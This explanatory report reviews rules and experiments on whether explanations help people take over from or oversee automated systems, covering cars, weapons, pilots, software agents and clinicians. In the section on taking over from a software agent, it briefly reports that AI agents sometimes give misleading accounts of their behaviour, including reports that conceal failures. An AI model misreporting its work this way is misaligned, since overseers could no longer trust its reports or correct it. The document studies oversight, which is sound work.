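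UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including cars with no driver, and scheduled it for adoption in June 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also provides for audits, tests and monitoring on the road. Assessors can examine all of this without understanding how the system selects each manoeuvre.

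### Weapons

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomy in its weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what, so a person does not have to approve each target.

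Under the directive, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements apply only to the interface, so a weapon could meet them even if the network that recognises its targets were opaque. The directive relies mainly on rigorous verification and realistic testing to establish confidence in the weapon's behaviour. It also applies the department's AI principles, under which relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and developers should use auditable methods and documentation.

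In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for stricter limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this ban concerns a weapon's effects, it does not obviously cover every weapon that contains a neural network. Users might be able to predict the effects of an opaque system very well if it were confined to a small area of open sea where the only possible targets were incoming missiles. They probably could not do so if the same system were used in a city. The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however explainable they are.

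No treaty devoted to autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts conducts them by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. The group's mandate was to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't specifically require explainable AI.

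### How the rules compare

These rules tend to require less explanation when a person has less time to act. Drivers get a symbol and at least ten seconds to respond, while investigators and rejected customers are entitled to know more about how the system reached its result.

| Rule | Who receives information, and when | What they must receive | Does it demand explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers, with the system | Accuracy, limits and help in interpreting output | Only where applicable |
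| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers, during use | The means to monitor, interpret, override and stop | No, it demands effective oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people, after a decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes, but not of inner workings |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Affected people, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, but not the algorithm |
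| EASA concept paper | Developers and investigators, before and after use | How inputs lead to outputs | Yes, as guidance |
| EASA concept paper | Pilots and controllers, mainly during use | Explanations suited to the task and the time available | Yes, where the task needs it, as guidance |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Drivers, during use and at a handoff | System status and a clear request to take over | No |
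| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators, during use | An understandable interface and feedback on status | No, it demands human judgement and testing |
| Red Cross position | Users of a weapon | Effects they can understand, predict and explain | Yes, of effects, as a proposal |

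## Do explanations help people take over control?

The UN regulation for Level 3 cars requires a clear request to take over, but not a reason for it. There is little experimental evidence that giving a reason would make urgent handoffs safer, and an earlier warning seems to help more. Explanations seem more useful to operators who supervise a machine continuously, provided the display suits the job. They may also help people who take over half-finished work from a software agent, but the evidence is limited.

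### The steps of a handoff

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat plays a game on a tablet. The car detects a crash ahead and sounds an alert. The driver has to notice the alert, look up, work out what is happening on the road, decide what to do, and steer and brake until the car is under steady control. These steps overlap, and a driver may well grab the wheel before understanding why.

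Researchers often time only the early steps. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handoffs in automated driving. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases from the literature, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, from four manufacturers, gave means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

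The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long a car should give drivers to take control, because some take far longer than most. Takeover time also depends on conditions. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

Drivers also make their first input long before they regain full control. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite research in which drivers took 3 to 4 seconds to look at the road, 7 to 8 seconds to get their hands and feet into position and press a button to confirm, and 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirrors and instruments. In another study, drivers took about 40 seconds to regain stable control. By these figures, the ten seconds that the UN regulation normally allows give drivers enough time to get their hands and feet into position but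 not to check the mirrors.

Deciding what to do takes time as well. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator experiments, each with 54 people, in which a car suggested what to do. The researchers compared drivers' choices with the best ones available, given the car's accuracy and the value people place on safety and saving time. Drivers who had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best choices. Those with less time tended to follow a simple, cautious rule, such as always avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested. Information that arrives too late for a driver to consider will probably have little effect on what the driver does.

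Drivers can respond faster when they have less time, but they may take over less well. In an experiment that both Liang and colleagues and Wiehr and colleagues cite, drivers who had five seconds before reaching a hazard responded after 2.1 seconds on average, while those who had seven seconds took 2.9 but took over better. A study that reports only faster responses therefore hasn't shown that handoffs became safer. Liang and colleagues calculate that the time researchers recommend giving drivers is about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. If the request comes much earlier than that, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

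Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled an industrial process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than a list of readings. Someone who has to act at once can use only a minimum of information. An explanation might supply a little of what is missing, but it can hardly replace half an hour of watching the process.

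### What explanations do for drivers

When an automated car hands control back to the driver, its message can describe the road ("Erratic car ahead") or explain why the system can no longer drive ("The camera has lost the lane markings"). A driver who is about to take over everything mainly needs to know about the road. The system's reasons matter more to a driver who will keep relying on part of it, or who has to decide whether to trust it again later.

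Experiments with drivers have mostly tested messages about the road. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 papers on displays for drivers and classified only three as showing the system's uncertainty. These experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether explaining how a neural network reached its output helps drivers.

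Wiehr and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and early warnings separately. Their 23 participants, all in their twenties, played a game on a tablet in a driving simulator until the car approached a construction zone. In every version, a beep 15 seconds before the zone was the signal to take over. In some versions, participants also received a spoken notice 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation, or both. A typical explanation was that an erratic red car had changed lanes three times in ten seconds and that its driver might be ill or drunk.

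Participants ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

| What participants received | Average rank | Time pressure felt (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen people ranked the combination of early notice and explanation first, but the early notice accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding an explanation to the notice improved the average rank by only 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and seems to have brought back much of the time pressure. Eight participants found the combination too long or too full of information. One participant forgot to take over because the explanation, which came straight after the beep, was distracting. Wiehr and colleagues report on preferences, workload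 and trust, but not on how well anyone drove, so we can't tell from their results which version was safest.

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) measured how 64 students drove in a simulator whose car braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. Some students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard neither. The study recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, but the messages made a significant difference to only one, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages.

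This result is weaker evidence for explanations than it first appears. Hearing the reason alone made no difference compared with hearing nothing. The reason helped only when it accompanied "Car is braking", a message that may have done harm by itself. Koo and colleagues suggest that this message made the students feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. The students who heard both messages drove most safely but felt worst about the experience, which is a reason not to judge explanations by whether people like them. The students also steered throughout, so the experiment did not involve a handoff.

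Other driving studies have had mixed results. Wiehr and colleagues cite one in which an early explanation of the right manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision. Telling drivers what to do may have left them less to decide. In a study that Colley and colleagues cite, a "Fog" alert made drivers more comfortable but slower to take over. In another, a strip of lights that showed hazards and planned manoeuvres throughout the drive led to better takeovers than one that signalled only the takeover request. This fits Bainbridge's observation, since the drivers could start building up a picture of the road before they needed it. Long messages can also be risky, because drivers may wait for them to end. In another study, a few drivers waited for a warning sound to finish before they took over, which led to a crash in the simulator.

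In several of the larger studies, participants did not drive. Colley and colleagues showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car reaching a construction site, then asked four factual questions about the scene, such as what the speed limit was. People who saw no takeover request or other information answered 1.72 questions correctly on average. The groups that saw one of eight displays averaged between 1.12 and 1.84, so the displays did not clearly improve awareness.

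The displays made people feel more able to take over. On a five-point scale, those who saw nothing rated their ability at 3.24, and those who saw only a visual warning rated it at 4.44. Those who also saw the reason for the request rated it at 4.12, so the reason did not add to their confidence. The displays were good at conveying the facts they contained, though. Only 2 of the 25 people who saw the warning and the reason knew the speed limit, compared with 16 of the 25 who saw a display that included it. Designers who know which fact a driver will need should probably display it.

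In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) based their explanations on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Their 340 participants watched six videos of automated driving. Depending on their group, they were told nothing, what the car had perceived, what it had perceived and what this meant, or both of these and what would happen next. Trust was highest among people who learned what the car had perceived and what it meant, but so was mental workload. Adding a prediction of what would happen next did not raise trust further, although drivers need that information to act in time. Because nobody had to take over, higher trust does not show whether they would have done so safely.

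An explanation after a handoff can't help with that handoff, but it might prepare the driver for the next one. Körber and colleagues, whose work Avetisyan and colleagues summarise, studied such explanations with 40 drivers in a simulator. Half learned the reason for each of three takeover requests after the takeover. They reported a better understanding of the system than the other drivers did, but they did not trust or accept it more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other drivers' trust stayed the same. This drop in trust could be a good thing if the car was weak at roadworks, but the study measured what drivers felt rather than whether they took over better the next time.

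People seem to want explanations most when they have the least time to use them. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people to rate how much 38 driving clips needed explaining. They tended to agree that near-crashes needed explaining, but disagreed about ordinary driving. In a near-crash, an explanation may have to wait until the danger has passed.

### Operators who can see what the machine is doing

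An operator who supervises drones or a power plant can study the machine's behaviour long before anything goes wrong. Researchers have tested whether transparent interfaces help such operators, usually by comparing displays that show more or less about the machine. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of these experiments and found that the benefits depended on the operator's job.

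In six experiments, people judged a machine's proposals, and transparency tended to help them accept good ones and reject bad ones without adding to their workload. In five others, people supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary, which is the closest of the three roles to a handoff. Transparency generally improved their performance too. In the remaining six, people only watched, and the results were unclear, partly because most of these studies had no performance to measure.

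One way of sharing control with a drone worked particularly well. The display showed the drone's past, present and planned flight path, with messages about which parts of the job it could still do. For example, the operator might get a message to control the drone's altitude and speed while it kept following its path. Operators had better situation awareness and a lower workload, and there was some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner. A message like this explains the machine's limits rather than its reasoning, and it leaves the person with less to take over.

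Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, so the other five deserve more weight. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the first two experiments in that paper made the automation of individual components more visible, for example by showing its activity next to the component on the operators' normal displays. The operators reported less workload, responded faster to faults and achieved more of their goals. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken feedback included which equipment had failed and why.

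In the third experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant, and two extra displays showed its past and current activities. This time, transparency did not improve situation awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Operators with the extra displays noticed fewer irregularities in the plant and did less checking. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators struggled to watch both the agent and the process. This result is worrying because the agent resembles today's autonomous systems more closely than the automated components in the first two experiments did.

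Meta-analyses have not settled the question. Researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately, without slowing their decisions or making the work feel harder. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Both could be right, since someone may judge a machine's advice better without doing the whole job better. The average may also mean little because the displays and jobs differed so much.

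An experiment with professional pilots found that transparency made things worse. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 US Army aviators four jobs to do at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target, and managing fuel. When the software estimated that a pilot had too much to do, it either switched on automation for one of the jobs or suggested this and let the pilot decide. The researchers varied which of these it did. They also varied the display, which showed what the automation was doing and why in some sessions and much less in others.

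Pilots with the more transparent display had a higher workload and were worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next, the opposite of what Vogl and colleagues expected. The extra information may have just given pilots more to read. Letting them decide when to hand over a job had a larger effect, and helped them keep track of the situation during the handover. The researchers recommend showing less by default, making explanations available on request, and asking for the pilot's consent.

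This experiment was mostly about handing work to a machine, which is easier than taking it back in an emergency. A pilot who can choose when to switch tasks can finish thinking about one before starting the next, but a driver approaching a crash scene usually has to take over before they can do that.

### Taking over from a software agent

A person who takes over from a software agent often has time to think, because many agents can stop and wait. The difficulty is how much they have to understand. Suppose an agent has spent four hours moving a shop's customer records to a new database, and stops because 300 records don't fit. The person who takes over needs to know which records the agent has moved, whether the shop is still using the old database, and which changes would be hard to undo.

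The agent's reasons also matter more here than a car's. Once a driver has taken the wheel, it hardly matters why the car chose its last lane. But if the agent deleted some records because it assumed customers with the same name were duplicates, the person taking over inherits that mistake. Someone who knows only that 300 records are left could finish the job without finding it. A useful handoff note would therefore cover the decisions the agent made as well as the current state of the work.

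*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what an overseer has to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the instructions it passes to them, its exchanges with other programs, and everything it produces. An agent generates this material faster than anyone can properly review it, and scatters it across components that may change or disappear. Few people could absorb a complete log. A summary would be easier to read, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that conceal failures.

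People also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became so detached from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. In the shop example, the plan might have listed only "remove duplicates", and a test that counted the remaining customers by name would not have revealed the error.

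Users may not notice how little they are following. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, participants often turned their attention elsewhere while an agent worked. Some did so deliberately, because the stakes were low or to save time. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, and some had kept exchanging messages with an AI system without really thinking about its output. A long record of approvals and replies is therefore weak evidence that someone is ready to take over. The findings rely on participants' recollections, so they cannot show how common such lapses are or how much harm they cause.

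### Losing the skill to take over

An explanation can tell people what has gone wrong, but they still need the skill to take control. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After long enough watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. If the plant then responds poorly, it is hard to tell whether the equipment is faulty or the operator has misjudged an action. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal.

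Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire the same skills. Operators without that experience may get little from an explanation that makes sense to those who have it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem for office work and programming. People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they find, and beginners may never learn to do the task well enough to judge it. Much of the support in their position paper comes from older forms of automation, chatbots and users' own reports, so it doesn't establish how quickly people lose skills by supervising agents. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the research on coding agents is consistent with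 it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses that make users think, and interfaces that help users regain situation awareness during and after an agent's work. They want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and maintain their skills in the underlying job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She added that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

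## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

In most experiments so far, explanations have not helped people catch a machine's mistakes. They tend to make people accept more of its advice, including wrong advice. The main exceptions are explanations that make a mistake easy to see, such as one that shows a proposed route running through a wall. Most participants had no training in oversight, but the results for doctors are not much better.

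### Counting the errors people catch

Good oversight means accepting a machine's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

With explanations, people can be more accurate on average yet catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two groups of people decide whether to accept each answer, and only one group sees explanations.

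| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| All answers accepted (out of 100) | 72 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 82 |

The group with explanations makes six more correct decisions than the group without them, but catches only half as many errors. Both groups have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations only make people more willing to accept the machine's answers. People with explanations miss six more errors and make twelve fewer needless rejections, so their decisions do more harm overall than the other group's if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless rejection. Asking people whether they trusted the machine or liked its explanations would not measure any of these effects.

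Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. If an AI makes the same recommendation for two loan applicants with identical details, and one repays while the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people rely on the AI when its expected performance is better than their own. This is fairer to an individual overseer, who can't foresee how each case will turn out. But researchers testing whether an explanation helps can count outcomes over many cases, where luck mostly evens out.

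### Average accuracy

In the early experiments that seemed to show explanations worked, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, and they would have done best by always agreeing.

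Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out this problem and avoided it by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by a person.

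On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. The differences on the other two tasks were also small enough to be due to chance. When a person rather than software chose the highlighted phrases for the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the phrases a person chose did not make participants significantly more accurate than the software's phrases did.

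*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

People added the most when they were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this supports Bainbridge's worry about people checking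 machines that outperform them.

Explanations may still help in some cases. Results in this meta-analysis varied widely between experiments, and there were too few experiments to tell whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. The meta-analysis also measured overall performance, so an average effect near zero could hide people accepting both more right answers and more wrong ones. To learn how explanations affect oversight, we have to look at the cases in which the machine was wrong.

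### Whether explanations simply persuade

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. If so, explanations should make them accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern with beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

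For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people found those reviews easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary of the AI.

The team also tried showing people evidence against the AI's answer. When the AI was unsure whether a review was positive, for example, the display highlighted the most negative words as well as the most positive ones. People agreed with the AI less often in these uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. This matters less for an overseer who only has to stop a machine, because a well-founded doubt may be enough.

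More recent experiments with written explanations also support the persuasion account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations made people more accurate, but only because they accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so accepting more of its advice was enough to raise their average accuracy.

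Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted the advice more often, even though the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its conclusions agreed or not. When the conclusions conflicted, people's decisions didn't change.

Explanations written by language models seem to have similar effects. According to Mishra and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made people more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, however, people relied less on wrong answers in particular, so some of them must have noticed the contradiction. Such contradictions may help people less as language models improve, if the models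 contradict themselves less often but are still sometimes wrong.

At least in some settings, showing people how a machine works can make them more critical of it rather than more easily persuaded. In an experiment by Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022, *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*), people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. Some came to trust the swarm mainly because it was reliable, and others mainly because they could see how it worked. The second group correctly rejected more of the swarm's recommendations.

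### Whether people read them

Another possibility is that people skip explanations because checking them takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or click a button to ask for help. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think.

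| Participants who found the right ingredient | Alone | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI improved people's results overall but made them much worse on the meals it got wrong. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of this harm came from the explanations and how much from the suggestions themselves.

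The explanations could in principle have exposed the AI's mistakes. They came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and whenever it was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed, for example, that the rice hadn't been listed, but few seem to have done so.

Cognitive forcing helped, but people still did worse on these meals than those who worked alone. It barely changed accuracy across all meals, so it probably also led people to reject some good advice. People didn't like cognitive forcing much. The more they trusted the AI or wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An organisation that chose its oversight tools based on users' preferences might therefore choose the wrong ones.

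More direct evidence that people skip explanations comes from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. As an attention test, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

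Participants may not have been careless. The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's initial choice, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. People took almost twice as long to make their final choice when the AI disagreed with them. Those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

People seem to read explanations mainly when they expect to learn something from them. For many tasks, that's a sensible way to save time. But an overseer who makes the same mistake as the machine can miss it, because no disagreement prompts them to read the explanation.

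### Explanations that make checking easier

A series of maze experiments provides the best support for Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted a route, which went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

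On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people shown the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, since a highlighted route saves the most work on a large maze.

Two variations support this interpretation. In one, the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), the same information in a form that was harder to check. People with the list accepted wrong answers as often as people with no explanation. In the other, the part of the route after the illegal move appeared in blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though the group was small.

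In a separate experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. People check a machine's answers more when checking is easier or when they have more to gain, so overreliance does not seem inevitable.

These results count against the idea that an explanation persuades people just by being there, since the written directions should then have increased overreliance, but they had no clear effect. The findings also suggest why people did so badly with the photographs of meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in such food tasks, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task.

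Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in 29 published results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was unclear whether the explanations had helped, because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

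The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were in, which makes a pattern easier to find. At least one of the five is also doubtful. Fok and Weld counted an experiment with quiz questions as a success for people and AI together, but the earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which both of them had worked on, lists it among the experiments in which the AI would have done better without people.

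A bigger limitation is that real mistakes are rarely as easy to spot as those in the maze study, where the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer contained an illegal move. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classes a film review as positive. As its explanation, it highlights a sentence praising the special effects, which seems plausible, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, leading a careful person to reject the answer.

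How much the highlighted text helps depends on whether it settles the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. Similarly, if a delivery drone does not land and shows its operator a live picture of a child on the landing pad, the operator can check the reason at a glance. If it shows only that wind and battery level contributed most to its decision, the operator still has to work out whether landing is safe.

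### Checking a robot's rules

Some engineers hope to make robots easier to check by giving people the exact rules that the robots follow. These rules are written as a formal specification, which states in precise logic what a system must and must not do. It can include time limits, such as reaching a certain place within ten steps. Because the robot can only choose plans that obey the specification, the specification accurately describes the limits on the robot's behaviour.

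In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could use such specifications to judge what a robot would do. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. For each specification, participants had to say whether all the plans it allowed would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

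On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, which are the ones an overseer needs to catch.

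Siu and colleagues think participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a specification that allows many winning plans can also allow one in which the robot walks into a red player. To confirm that the specification is safe, a person has to consider every plan it allows, which is much harder than following a single route through a maze. The result fits Fok and Weld's account well, since an exact description of a robot's limits is little help if people can't work out what it implies.

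Participants preferred specifications in plain English to formulas or diagrams, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An organisation that used its experts' confidence to decide which specifications to recheck would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

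Participants in the experiment were new to the task, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate how well people would check real robots. The experiment does show that claims of interpretability need testing. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested this on anyone except the authors. They suggest showing people examples of what a robot might do under a specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications rather than approve one.

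### Doctors and other trained overseers

The largest of these experiments with professionals gives little reason to think that expertise solves the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

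Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of them also saw image-based explanations.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

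According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased model showed that it was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians who saw the explanations were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left them less accurate than they were without any AI.

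The persuasion account doesn't fit this result well, because the explanations did not clearly make the biased model more harmful. The clinicians may have paid little attention to them, or may not have understood what the highlighting meant. Even a clinician who understood it would still have had to diagnose the patient, and a highlighted bone doesn't show whether someone has pneumonia. So the explanations gave clinicians a reason to distrust the model, but were a poor way to verify its answer. We can't tell from the experiment which of these problems mattered most.

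A smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's predictions, and then with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, but only to 88.5% when explanations were added, and that further gain was not significant. The evidence in this field is generally weak, as the reviewers rated only eight of the studies they found, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

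Trained overseers might still benefit more from explanations than most of these experiments suggest. They know more about the task and have more to lose from a mistake, so checking should seem more worthwhile to them. They may also use the same system for months, long enough to learn where it tends to fail, which a fifteen-minute experiment can't measure. Fok and Weld accept that accurate explanations could help people build this understanding over time.

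But in other ways the experiments were easier than real oversight. The AI was wrong in 16% to 35% of cases in the experiments with reviews, logic questions, meals, mazes and cars. A machine in regular use may be wrong once in a thousand cases, so its overseer gets little practice at spotting errors and may come to expect none. The AI in these experiments also gave advice and waited for an answer, so the results apply most directly to people who approve a machine's proposals one at a time.

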